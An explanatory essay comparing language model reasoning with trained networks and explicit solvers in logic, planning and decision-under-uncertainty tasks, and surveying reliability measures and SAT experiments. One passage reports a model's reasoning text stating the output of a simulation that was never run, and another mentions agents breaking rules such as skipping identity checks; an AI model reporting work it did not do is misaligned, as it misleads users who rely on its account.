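# How reliable language model reasoning is in decision tasks, compared with trained networks and explicit models

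## Decision problems and three ways of reasoning about them

A decision problem consists of a situation, a set of possible actions and a standard for judging outcomes. Its solution is an action or a course of action. Until about the 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence mostly wrote a separate program for each problem. In *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, Geffner (2018) describes the later growth of two more general tools: learners, which infer behaviour from data or experience, and solvers, which compute answers from a formal description of the problem. Large language models (LLMs), networks trained to predict text, are a more recent option. A person describes the problem in ordinary words and the network writes an answer, often after intermediate text known as a chain of thought.

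The reliability of that written reasoning has changed quickly. Studies up to about 2024 mostly found that language models failed at even simple planning tasks. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025, since revised) found that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more tasks than planning programs that had won tracks of the 2023 International Planning Competition. Trained networks and formal descriptions remain natural comparisons for language models because each goes wrong in its own way. Three examples are enough to show most of the differences: a logic question, a delivery and a machine that may need repair.

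### Deduction

Deduction means working out whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules. A textbook section, *Propositional Definite Clauses*, uses the wiring of a building as its example. The reasoner is told, among other facts, that the outside supply is live, circuit breaker 1 works, switch 3 is up and light 2 is in working order. The rules have the form "wire 4 is live if wire 3 is live and switch 3 is up". The reasoner must work out whether light 2 is lit.

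Forward chaining is an algorithm that keeps a list of established statements, starting with the facts. It looks for a rule whose conditions are all on the list, adds the rule's conclusion, and repeats until no rule yields anything new. Here the live supply makes wire 5 live. Wire 5 and the working breaker make wire 3 live, wire 3 and the raised switch make wire 4 live, and wire 4 brings power to light 2. Since light 2 works, it is lit. This takes five rule applications. If someone asks whether component 6 is a light, the algorithm returns "no", but this means only that the facts and rules do not settle whether it is.

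A proof procedure is *sound* if every conclusion it derives follows from the facts and rules. It is *complete* if it can derive every conclusion that follows from them. A procedure can have one property without the other. For example, a procedure that never derives anything is sound and one that derives every statement is complete, but neither is useful.

Forward chaining is both sound and complete. If it ever added statements that do not follow, one of them would be the first. The conditions of the rule that produced it would already be on the list, so they would follow, and the statement would then follow too, which is a contradiction. Completeness is easier to lose. A backward search starts from the question and looks for rules that would establish it. Given the fact c and the rules "g if a", "a if b", "b if a" and "g if c", g follows from c by the last rule. But a backward search that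 always tries the first available rule goes from g to a, from a to b, and from b back to a, and never stops unless the programmer has built in a check for loops.

### Planning

Planning asks for a sequence of actions that turns a starting situation into one that meets a goal. In the example that Corrêa and colleagues use, a truck has to deliver a package from Paris to London. Researchers usually write such tasks in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which splits the description into two files. The domain file defines the kinds of object, the relations between them and the available actions. One way to write the action of driving is this:

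```
(:action drive
  :parameters   (?t - truck ?from ?to - city)
  :precondition (and (at ?t ?from) (connected ?from ?to))
  :effect       (and (not (at ?t ?from)) (at ?t ?to)))
```

The question marks mark variables, so a single entry covers every truck and every pair of cities. The precondition is that, before the action, the truck is at its starting point and a road leads to the destination. The effect deletes one fact and adds another. Standard test domains follow the same pattern with more detail. In the Driverlog domain, which *ActionReasoningBench* (2024) reprints, driving changes a truck's location this way, but drivers must also board and leave the trucks and walk along paths to reach them.

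The task file then gives the particular case:

```
(:objects truck1 - truck  package1 - package  paris london - city)
(:init (at truck1 paris) (at package1 paris) (connected paris london))
(:goal (at package1 london))
```

In this notation, any fact missing from the starting list counts as false. The truck can therefore drive to London but not back, because the list does not include a connection from London to Paris. The present goal does not require a return trip, and the plan is to load the package, drive to London and unload it.

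A validator is a program that checks such a plan by replaying it. It confirms that the truck and the package are in the same city before loading, replaces "package in Paris" with "package in truck", and checks the precondition of driving. It continues this way through the last step, then checks whether the goal has been reached. A plan that starts by driving passes the checks on the drive but then fails, because the package is still in Paris.

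Finding a plan is harder than checking one. This example has six possible states, because the truck is in either city and the package is in either city or in the truck. With five trucks, ten cities and twenty packages, there are about 3 × 10²⁸ states, far too many to list, so a planner, the algorithm that finds the plan, searches selectively. Geffner explains that a common way to guide the search is to solve an easier version of the task, in which actions add facts but never delete any. In that version, a truck that has driven from Paris to London is in both cities. The number of steps in the easier solution is used to estimate how many steps away the real goal is. This estimate can be wrong. For example, if the goal also required the truck to end up in Paris, the easier version would count that as done from the start and leave out the drive back.

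A planner is sound if every plan it returns works in the world as described, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists, given enough time and memory. The time condition matters because complete planning algorithms can need time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. A language model that writes out a plan guarantees neither soundness nor completeness. Corrêa and colleagues compensated for the lack of soundness by checking every plan with VAL, a standard validator, and discarding those that failed. Discarding failed plans cannot restore completeness, because it cannot supply a plan that the language model did not find.

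### Choice under uncertainty

The third problem, unlike the truck example, involves chance. A machine has a fault with probability 0.10. An alarm goes off for 90% of faulty machines and 20% of machines without a fault. Repair costs 20 whether or not the machine is faulty, and it always fixes the fault if there is one. An unrepaired fault costs 100. The alarm has just gone off, and the operator must decide whether to order the repair.

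It helps to picture 1,000 such machines:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Sound | 180 | 720 | 900 |
| Total | 270 | 730 | 1,000 |

Of the 270 machines with an alarm, 90 have a fault, which is one in three. Bayes' rule, the general formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the same figure:

P(fault | alarm) = P(alarm | fault) × P(fault) / P(alarm) = (0.90 × 0.10) / (0.90 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.09 / 0.27 = 1/3

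The vertical bar means "given". The probability before the evidence, 0.10, is the prior, and the revised one, 1/3, is the posterior.

If the probability of a fault is p, leaving the machine alone costs 100p on average. Repair costs 20, so it is cheaper when p is above 0.20. After an alarm, leaving the machine alone costs about 33 on average, so the operator should repair it. If there is no alarm, the probability of a fault is 10 in 730, or 1.4%, so the operator should not repair it. This policy costs 6.4 per machine on average, compared with 10 for never repairing and 20 for always repairing.

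The machine is probably sound even after the alarm, but repairing it is still the right decision because leaving a faulty machine unrepaired costs much more than repairing a sound one. Assuming that the most likely state is true therefore leads to the wrong decision here.

Most practical decisions come in sequences, in which each action affects later choices. A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a sequence by its states, the actions available in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and the cost or reward of each step. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier ones. If a gauge showed the machine's true wear each week, and wear grew partly by chance, the weekly choice between running and servicing the machine would be an MDP. The solution to an MDP is a policy, a rule that gives an action for every state.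 The standard method, dynamic programming, finds the best action for the last step first and then works backwards.

In a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the decision maker can't see the true state and has only evidence about it, such as the alarm. The policy therefore has to use a belief, which is a probability distribution over the possible states. In this example, the probability of a fault rises from 0.10 to 1/3 when the alarm sounds.

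This makes a difference if the operator can reset the alarm and take a second reading before deciding. Suppose that the second reading is independent of the first, given the machine's condition, and that waiting does no damage. Another alarm would raise the probability of a fault to 69%, and silence would lower it to 6%, below the threshold for repair. The second alarm sounds with probability 0.43, and the operator then repairs the machine at a cost of 20. Otherwise the operator leaves the machine alone, at an average cost of just under 6. The overall average cost is 12, compared with 20 for repairing at once. Gathering information is therefore an action with its own value, and the second reading is worth taking if it costs less than 8. Kochenderfer (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, treats aircraft collision avoidance as a POMDP for similar reasons. Radar measurements are imperfect,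 pilots vary in how they respond to a warning, and the system has to decide whether to warn now or wait.

### How each reasoner handles the alarm

A language model receives the story and its numbers as text and writes a chain of thought. A good chain might count out 1,000 machines as above, find that the probability of a fault is one third, compare the expected cost of leaving the machine alone (33) with the cost of repair (20), and recommend the repair. A chain that stops after noting that two in three alarms are false recommends leaving the machine alone, which costs about 13 more on average. A chain that mistakes the 90% detection rate for the probability of a fault still recommends the repair, so an observer who sees only the recommendation cannot tell it from the sound calculation. If the repair cost 40, the two would give different recommendations. The sound calculation would recommend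 leaving the machine alone, because one third is below the new threshold of 0.40, while the confused one would still recommend the repair, because 90% is far above it.

A language model needs pretraining on a very large body of text, but nobody has to prepare anything about machines or alarms. Whether it then calculates correctly depends a good deal on the chain of thought. In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) described to language models a fictional world of eight protein classes, gave them the prior and the exact probabilities behind every experiment, and asked for the posterior as results came in. Without a chain of thought, five open-weight models gave posteriors far from the correct ones. The newer models often identified the most likely class but gave it too much or too little probability, an error that matters when a decision depends on a threshold. Three of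 the five also had a reasoning mode, and using it made their posteriors nearly exact. The remaining errors were mostly in arithmetic.

A supervised reasoner, a network trained on solved examples, receives only a reading, "alarm" or "no alarm", and returns the action that its training cases associate with that reading. It needs labelled cases beforehand, and what it learns depends heavily on how they were labelled. If a competent engineer chose the actions, the cases show a repair after every alarm and the network learns the right policy. Kochenderfer notes that this approach, known as behavioural cloning, works well when an expert knows the best action for a representative range of situations. If someone instead labelled the cases with hindsight, marking "repair" wherever a fault came to light and "leave" everywhere else, two thirds of the alarm cases would be labelled "leave". A network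 trained to match as many labels as possible would then learn to ignore the alarm, and the error would not show in its training score. If the price of repair rises to 40, a network trained under the old price keeps repairing until someone retrains it or includes the price in its input.

The explicit method takes the five numbers in the story, applies Bayes' rule and compares costs. If a price changes, only one number has to be updated. The method needs no training cases, but somebody usually has to estimate the probabilities from past records, and errors in those estimates can make the answer wrong. In this example, repair after an alarm is the right choice as long as more than 1 in 19 machines (about 5.3%) have faults. If only 4% have faults and the operator has entered 10%, the method recommends repairs that cost more than they save, even though the calculation is correct.

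### Definitions

Geffner points out that learners and solvers both map inputs to outputs. A learner derives this mapping from data in advance, while a solver uses a model to compute the output for each input as it arrives. In Atari video games, a learner, the trained network DQN, and a solver, the search algorithm IW(1), played about equally well. DQN needed a great deal of training and then moved at once, while IW(1) needed no training and took about half a second per move.

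A *language model* is a network trained to predict text, which receives the problem in words and answers by generating more text. A *reasoning model* is a language model trained further, usually by reinforcement learning (training by reward for success), to write a long chain of thought before answering. A *supervised reasoner* is a network trained on solved examples of one class of problem and then applied to new cases of that class. An *explicit model* is a written description of states, actions, outcomes and goals, from which an algorithm computes a decision. *From model-based learning to model-free behaviour with Meta-Interpretive Learning* (2025) describes the trade-off in using an explicit model. A solver with a model can predict the effects of its future actions and plan ahead, but it needs knowledge of its environment that a system acting without a model does not need.

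An explicit method needs both a description and an algorithm that computes from it. The rule "if the alarm sounds, repair" is written out explicitly, but it contains no probabilities or costs from which an algorithm could work out anything else.

### Borderline cases

A language model trained further on thousands of solved delivery tasks is a supervised reasoner for those tasks, even though it still reads and writes text, because its answers depend on solved examples of that class. It is still an ordinary language model when asked about the faulty machine. The boundary is not entirely sharp, since pretraining text may also contain solved puzzles. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of such familiarity in the reasoning text of Gemini 3.1 Pro, after replacing every meaningful name in the tasks with a random string. In four of the eight domains, the model regularly identified the original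 in its reasoning text, for instance naming the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban from its structure alone, so familiarity may explain some of its success there. In the other four, it never named the domain and its performance hardly fell. Familiarity is therefore at most a partial explanation, and it seems reasonable to keep classing general-purpose systems of this kind as language models.

A reasoning model may also track states in its text, writing after each action where the truck is and what it carries. This resembles an explicit model, except that no algorithm computes each new state from the last. The network generates these lines as it generates all text, so it can unload a package in London that it never loaded in Paris. Filbry and colleagues found an example in a harder version of their protein task, where the posterior has no exact formula and calls for simulation. The reasoning text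 correctly stated that a simulation was needed, but in some cases it then reported the output of one that was never run. When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a Python environment, it wrote a working simulation and its posteriors came close to the correct ones. In this combined approach, the language model writes the explicit model and the computer does the calculation, so reliability depends on both.

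*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) instead defines the reasoning of language model agents as a step-wise greedy policy, which picks whatever action looks best at the current state, and contrasts it with planning that looks ahead. A greedy policy that scored actions by the truck's distance from London would send the truck off without the package. This is a real weakness, but the definition seems too narrow for what language models do, since a model can follow one line of action in its chain of thought, find a problem and go back to try another. Whether a given system does this well has to be tested.

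A language model can also be given the solution to a decision problem. *Bellman Language Models* (2026) describes a customer support agent in which an algorithm solves a decision process, a controller carries out the resulting policy, and the language model writes only the turns that the policy does not cover. For comparison, the same language model is given the policy as text and has to follow it without the controller. The decisions in that text come from an explicit model, but the language model still has to apply the right one at each turn, and it can fail to do so even if the policy is perfect.

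Chess engines mix the approaches more thoroughly. AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, searches through possible continuations using the exact rules of the game, while a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates which side is better placed in the positions the search reaches. Geffner calls it an effective integration of a learner and a solver. By the definitions above, the full engine is an explicit method with a learned component, because a search over the written-down rules selects the move. If the network chose moves without the search, the engine would be a trained network, and close to a supervised one, because the network learned to imitate the results of the search during training. The rules guarantee that every move the engine plays is legal, but its choice among legal moves depends on learned estimates, which can be wrong.

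## What reliability means and how it is measured

Two systems with the same error rate can differ greatly in how much a user can depend on them. Suppose system A always solves the same 90% of the problems in a test and always fails on the other 10%. System B has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt at any problem, regardless of earlier attempts. Both have an average accuracy of 90%. A user who knows which problems system A fails on can send those elsewhere and trust it with the rest. The user can't predict which problems system B will fail on, but a second attempt usually succeeds where the first one failed.

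Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system does its job without failure for a given period under given conditions. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, argue that this definition does not yet fit language model agents, which act through tools such as a web browser or a database. Nobody can list in advance the tasks and conditions an agent will meet, and it is often unclear what counts as a failure. For instance, an agent may reach the right result by breaking a rule. Failure is easier to identify in planning and logic problems, because a validator can determine whether a plan has failed. It is still uncertain which problems a user will bring, so System A's 90% is a good forecast only for a user whose problems resemble the test.

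### Repeated attempts

Two measures tell the systems apart. *pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, and *pass^k* is the chance that all k succeed. If a single attempt at a given problem succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = average over problems of 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = average over problems of p^k

System A has p = 1 on nine tenths of the problems and p = 0 on the rest, while system B has p = 0.9 on every problem.

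| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt succeeds (pass@1) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| All of four attempts succeed (pass^4) | 0.90 | 0.656 |
| At least one of four succeeds (pass@4) | 0.90 | 0.9999 |
| Majority of three is right | 0.90 | 0.972 |

The last row shows the result of asking each system three times and taking the answer that comes up at least twice. System B then succeeds if all three answers are right (probability 0.729) or exactly two are (0.243). System A gains nothing, because it repeats its mistakes. Voting works when a question has one right answer, such as "yes" or "one third". It is less useful for plans, since two valid plans can differ at every step.

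Pass@4 is useful in practice only if the user can check answers. A user with a validator can run system B four times and keep any plan that passes, and at least one almost always does. Otherwise, the user may not know which of the four answers to believe.

Most real systems lie between A and B. If average accuracy is 90% and the attempts at each problem are independent, pass^4 must lie between 0.656 and 0.90, and a higher value means the failures are more concentrated on particular problems. When there are few runs, raising the observed success rate to the fourth power overestimates pass^4 on average. For example, if a system solves a problem in five of six attempts, this method gives 0.48. A better estimate is the fraction of all possible sets of four attempts that contain no failure. There are fifteen such sets and five of them leave out the failure, so the estimate is one third.

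### Errors in a chain of steps

Small error rates matter more when a task has many steps. If each step succeeds with probability 0.99, the chance of completing 70 steps without an error is 0.99^70, or about 0.49. This calculation is a familiar reason for doubting that language models can handle long tasks. It assumes that all steps are equally risky, errors are independent and nobody corrects them.

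Unequal error rates can raise or lower the chance of success, even when the average error rate stays the same. If 69 of the 70 steps never fail and one succeeds only 30% of the time, the average error rate per step is still 1%, but the whole chain succeeds only 30% of the time. If the error rates instead differ between tasks, with half of all tasks free of errors and the other half having an error rate of 2% per step, the average chance of success is 62%.

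Errors also tend to cluster. An agent that misreads the goal may get dozens of steps wrong in the same run. In the extreme case, every step goes wrong in 1% of runs and no step goes wrong in the others, so each step has an error rate of 1% but 99% of runs succeed. When a chain needs every step to be right, its success rate depends on the chance that each step goes wrong given that all the earlier ones were right. If that chance is 1% at each of the 70 steps, the answer of 0.49 is exact, even if errors are not independent. But an error rate measured over whole runs includes the steps after the first mistake, so it will be too high for this calculation where one mistake leads to others, as in the error bound for imitation learning.

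The assumption about correction probably matters most. If an agent corrects half of its errors before they do damage, its chance of success rises from 0.49 to 0.70. If it corrects nine in ten, the chance is 0.93. Whether an error can be corrected depends on the task as well as the agent. In the delivery example, a truck that left Paris without its package could not recover because there was no road back.

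### Consistency, robustness, predictability and safety

Rabanser and colleagues propose a broader set of measures. They surveyed standards in fields such as aviation, nuclear power and car making, and derived four dimensions of reliability from them. They then tested agents built on 15 OpenAI, Google and Anthropic language models released between March 2024 and May 2026. The newest were GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

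The agents worked on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. In τ-bench, the agent handles requests from a simulated airline customer and changes bookings in a database. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Earlier work had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so the main results use the other 26. Each agent attempted every task five times. Where the settings allowed, the researchers turned off the language model's random word choice, so that the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load.

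*Consistency* means behaving the same way when nothing has changed. For outcomes, the researchers average (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of successful runs on each task. This value is 1 for a task that the system always completes or always fails, and 0 for one that it completes half the time. System A above would score 1 and system B 0.64. If estimated from five runs, system B's score would be about 0.71 on average, because a small sample tends to understate variation.

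Two further measures compare the actions an agent takes from run to run. One compares how often each type of action occurs, and the other counts the edits needed to turn one sequence of actions into another. If an agent searches for flights, checks the policy and books on one run, but checks the policy before searching on the next, it scores 1 on the first measure because the mix of actions is identical, and 0.33 on the second because the order differs. A last measure covers variation in cost, time and the number of tool calls.

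*Robustness* is accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, capped at 1. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% scores 0.9, as does one that falls from 40% to 36%. The researchers made each tool call fail with a probability of 20%, renamed data fields, and changed date formats. They also had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos and abbreviations. These changes are mild compared with those in the obfuscation tests used in planning, which replace every meaningful name.

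*Predictability* is whether an agent can tell when it is likely to be wrong. After each task, the researchers asked the agent for its confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. An agent is *calibrated* if its stated confidence matches its success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. To measure calibration, the researchers grouped the answers by confidence, took the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and subtracted the weighted average gap from 1.

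Calibration alone can be uninformative. If system A solves 90% of problems and reports 90% confidence on every one, it is perfectly calibrated, but nobody can tell from this which problems it will fail on. *Discrimination* measures how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher confidence. The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure), which the researchers subtract from 1 so that higher is better. System A would score 0.91. If it reported 100% on the problems it can solve and 0% on the others, it would score 1.

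*Safety*, in the narrow sense used here, combines how often an agent breaks a rule with how much harm this does. Another language model checked each run for violations such as refunding the wrong amount or skipping an identity check. If violations occur in 10% of tasks and their average severity is 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the safety score is 1 − 0.10 × 0.5 = 0.95. The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score, which is the average of the other three dimensions, because an average can hide a rare catastrophe.

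Accuracy rose steadily over the two years these releases span, while overall reliability improved only a little. The gain in reliability was moderate on τ-bench and barely visible on GAIA. Most agents handled failing tools and changed formats well, but some were still sensitive to rewording, especially on GAIA. Agents tended to choose the same types of action on each run but in a different order, and whether they succeeded often varied from run to run. Reasoning models were more reliable on average than other language models, though their advantage in accuracy was larger.

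Scale Labs, which publishes results for the expert-level test Humanity's Last Exam, reported large calibration errors, meaning gaps between models' confidence and their actual accuracy, when the test first appeared in early 2025. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had clearly improved in newer language models, especially Claude models, although most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, which is how well confidence separates successes from failures, improved less consistently, with some gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. An agent's average confidence can therefore be close to its overall success rate even if its confidence on each task is a poor guide to which ones it got wrong.

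Two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as A and B do. Rabanser and colleagues accept that perfect accuracy would remove this problem, since a system that is always right is also always consistent, but they argue that agents are far from it on realistic tasks.

That reply is sound, but the measures are less independent of accuracy than the researchers suggest. An agent that nearly always fails gets a high score for outcome consistency. If its accuracy then rises from 5% to 50%, its consistency can fall sharply even though it has become more useful. Above 50%, consistency tends to rise with accuracy, and at 95% accuracy the score cannot be lower than 0.81. This may help explain why smaller language models often scored as well as or better than larger ones on consistency. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways of solving a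 task. They also note that some agents were more consistent on the hardest GAIA tasks, probably because they failed them every time.

The slow rise in overall reliability is therefore partly due to how the score is built. The gap between pass@k and pass^k shows, independently of the score, that agents often succeed on one run and fail on the next. However, this finding comes from two benchmarks, one with only 26 tasks, and from a single set of supporting software for each.

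### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tests newer language models on much simpler questions, with 544 elementary prompts given to 18 models. In one, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must give the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

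The prompts in Humanity's First Exam form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the same logic. Under the main measure, family pass^4, a language model earns credit for a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on all four attempts, or 16 right answers out of 16 (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The researchers sampled each prompt six times, without web search or code.

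The five best language models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single attempt, but averaged only 85.8% on family pass^4. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. The models rarely fell short because they were unable to solve a family. All five leaders scored 100% on family pass@4, the corresponding measure of whether a model can solve a family at least once.

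A drop of this kind is partly arithmetic, because answering all 16 prompts in a family correctly is harder than answering one. GPT-6.2 Astra answered 97.8% of prompts correctly on a single attempt. If its errors had been random, like those of system B, it would have answered every prompt correctly in about 70% of families. It did so in 92.4%, so its errors must be concentrated in a small number of families, and it is more reliable on most of the others than its average suggests. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, warns that an accuracy of 96% to 98% could still mean failing most multi-step tasks. If errors were independent, that would happen once tasks reached 17 steps at 96% accuracy or 35 steps at 98%. The concentration of errors makes this a poor forecast, since a task that avoids the problems the model tends to get wrong could run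 much longer, and one that includes them could fail at once.

Errors of visual perception made up 73% of wrong answers across the test, with misjudged positions, directions or paths accounting for 31% and miscounted objects for 23%. Reasoning for longer before answering helped much less with these errors than with text and symbols. According to Rojas, 228 of the 544 prompts (42%) contain no image. These prompts can account for at most 27% of the wrong answers, so their error rate must be well below the average. The overall figures are therefore of rather little use for judging how models perform on decision problems stated in words.

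They also overstate how often language models fail on everyday questions. An original question entered the test only if at least one of five models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, got it wrong at least once in four attempts. Kelly and colleagues also chose questions on which a failure would look absurd. Two of the five models came from Google, two from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, which could have tilted the test slightly in OpenAI's favour.

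People also make mistakes on these questions. Faisal reports that at least three of four human raters answered each original question correctly, but that their average accuracy on a single attempt was 90.8%. The best language models score higher on a single attempt, though on a different set of prompts. There is no family score for people, so it is hard to say how far the language models fall short of human consistency.

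### Wrong answers and missing answers

Coverage, the number of test tasks for which a system finds a valid plan, doesn't distinguish between returning no plan and returning one that doesn't work. Planners that fail usually return nothing because they run out of time or memory, while language models that fail usually return an invalid plan.

Suppose a planner and a language model each solve 80 of 100 delivery tasks. For the other 20, the planner returns nothing and the language model returns faulty plans. If it costs $10 to have a person plan a delivery and $100 to carry out a faulty plan, the planner's failures cost $200 and the language model's cost $2,000. A validator removes most of this difference by replaying each plan and discarding the faulty ones, as it did in the comparison by Corrêa and colleagues. But a recommendation to repair a machine has no steps to replay, so a user often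 has to accept or reject it without this check. A comparison meant to guide such a user should count right, wrong and missing answers separately, and state how much time each system had.

A language model can also decline to answer when it is unsure. If a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −c and declining scores 0, then answering has a higher expected score than declining only when the probability p of being right satisfies p − c(1 − p) > 0, which means p > c / (1 + c). If c = 4, the threshold is 80%. Applying this rule well requires confidence that is calibrated and tends to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

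Rabanser and colleagues tested whether accuracy rises when an agent's least confident answers are discarded. Accuracy rose modestly for most agents on GAIA. On τ-bench, discarding answers by confidence worked no better than discarding them at random for most agents, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 showed a modest gain. So for most of these agents, declining to answer when confidence was low would have been a weak substitute for a validator.

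Giving no answer is not always less harmful than giving a wrong one. In aircraft collision avoidance, the planes keep moving while the computer searches, so giving no warning is itself a decision. A missing answer is also different from the answer "no plan exists". A complete planner can establish that no plan exists by exhausting the possibilities, but not if it runs out of time first. When a language model writes that a task is impossible, an ordinary validator cannot check the claim, because there is no plan to replay.

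## Where language models fail on logical problems

Forward chaining keeps a list of established statements and adds to it only what a rule allows. A language model has no separate list. It computes a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) from the text so far, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. In the wiring example, the line "wire 4 is live" appears in a chain of thought because the network gave those words a high enough probability, whether or not a rule supports them. The text can therefore mix given facts, valid conclusions and mistakes, and later lines can build on any of them. Reasoning models often check earlier lines, but they generate these checks in the same way, so the checks can be wrong too. Only a separate program, such as a proof checker, can guarantee that each step is valid.

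A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, can still be built to deduce correctly. *Solver-Hard Is Not Model-Hard* (Verma, 2026) cites one that Pan and colleagues constructed in 2025. It solves a standard class of logic problems by trying out values and backtracking in its chain of thought. This shows that suitable network weights exist, but not that ordinary training finds them.

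Researchers have proposed four main causes of error. A network trained to produce likely text may give the usual answer instead of the correct one. It may lose track of which facts hold at a given point. It may respond to irrelevant surface features of a problem, such as its length or the names in it. Or it may stop searching before it has covered every case. Several of these causes can contribute to the same error, and the wrong answer alone isn't enough to identify them.

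### A formula with and without a solution

Many of the experiments use the satisfiability problem, or SAT, because researchers can generate new instances freely and a solver can supply the correct answers. A SAT problem has variables, each true or false, and a set of clauses. Each clause lists alternatives, at least one of which must hold. The task is to determine whether some choice of values satisfies every clause.

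Suppose that a, b and c stand for "Ann comes to dinner", "Ben comes" and "Cara comes", and that there are three clauses:

```
a or b
(not a) or b
(not b) or c
```

If Ben stayed away, the first clause would require Ann to come and the second would require her to stay away. So Ben must come, and by the third clause Cara must come too. Ann can come or stay away, so two of the eight possible guest lists work and the formula is satisfiable.

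Now add a fourth clause:

```
(not b) or (not c)
```

With the extra clause, Ben and Cara can no longer both come. But the first two clauses still require Ben, and the third requires Cara if Ben comes. No guest list satisfies every clause, so the formula is now unsatisfiable.

To prove that a formula is satisfiable, it is enough to find one guest list and check that it meets every clause. Proving a formula unsatisfiable requires ruling out every list, and the number of lists doubles with each variable. If every clause has at most two alternatives, as here, the problem is called 2-SAT, and fast algorithms exist for it. With three alternatives per clause (3-SAT), no known algorithm is fast on every instance, although modern solvers handle many large ones.

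### The bias towards "satisfiable"

*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested 12 language models, including GPT-5, o1 and Claude Opus 4, first on random 3-SAT formulas with 75 variables. Nearly all such formulas are satisfiable when the number of clauses per variable is well below about 4.26, and nearly all are unsatisfiable when it is well above that. Most of the models were almost always right at 3.5 clauses per variable and almost always wrong at 5 or more, the same pattern a program would produce if it printed "satisfiable" every time. GPT-5 and o1 were the clear exceptions, with much higher accuracy on the dense formulas.

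To remove this effect, the researchers built matched pairs by changing one literal (a variable or its negation) or deleting one clause in an unsatisfiable formula, until a solver confirmed that the result was satisfiable. The dinner party with and without its fourth clause would be such a pair. A language model earns credit only if it classifies both formulas correctly. Always answering "satisfiable" gives an accuracy of 50% but a pair score of 0%, while guessing at random gives an expected pair score of 25%.

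Each test size had 70 pairs. Pair scores were close to 100% on the smallest formulas, but at 25 variables the models without long reasoning typically scored below 20%. This is worse than random guessing, which suggests that they tended to give the same answer to both formulas in a pair. GPT-5 scored 79% at 25 variables and 35% at 50, but only about 20% of its runs at 50 variables finished before the time limit. The 35% must leave out unfinished runs, because a pair can't be correct unless both of its runs finish. GPT-5 therefore failed at that size mainly by running out of time.

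The bias toward "satisfiable" is consistent with the idea that language models tend to give the likelier answer, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. A model that stops searching for a contradiction too soon would also answer "satisfiable". The prompt also asked for the number of decisions and dead ends in the search, but the reported numbers did not peak on the problems where a real solver has to search most. They are therefore poor evidence that the models carried out the search they described.

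When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 2-SAT, GPT-5 kept a high pair score up to 50 variables, while Claude Opus 4 failed almost completely beyond 10. So GPT-5's decline on 3-SAT seems to depend on how much search a problem needs as well as on its length.

GPT-5 is no longer a good guide to the best systems, since OpenAI had reached GPT-6.2 by the time of Humanity's First Exam in November 2026. *SAT-RL* (Sun and Meel, 2026) reports results for some later models on 525 yes-or-no story puzzles built from SAT formulas. GPT-5.6 Luna answered 92% correctly and Claude Sonnet 5 answered 93%, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 56%, little better than guessing. These puzzles are not matched pairs, so the scores can't be compared directly with GPT-5's.

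### Correct verdicts with invalid solutions

A language model can also answer "satisfiable" correctly without having found a solution. In *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems*, Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) therefore asked seven open-weight models for variable values as well as a verdict. They used 2-SAT formulas with a known structure, ten for each setting, and worded each formula in six ways.

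In one family, the clauses form a contradictory cycle. The dinner party is a small example. If Ben comes, Cara comes, and if Cara comes, Ben stays away. If Ben stays away, Ann comes, and if Ann comes, Ben comes. Whichever Ben chooses, the clauses imply the opposite. The reasoner has to follow the whole chain to see that the formula is unsatisfiable.

In another family, some variables are free and every other variable has to equal a particular free variable or its opposite. These formulas are always satisfiable and need no trial and error. The reasoner can choose any values for the free variables and copy or reverse them for the rest. The results for three of the models were as follows:

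| | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen3-Next 80B | GPT-OSS 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradictory cycle, 5 clauses: correct verdict | 0% | 100% | 92% |
| Contradictory cycle, 100 clauses: correct verdict | 20% | 77% | 40% |
| Linked variables, 10 clauses: correct verdict | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Linked variables, 10 clauses: valid values | 2% | 92% | 83% |
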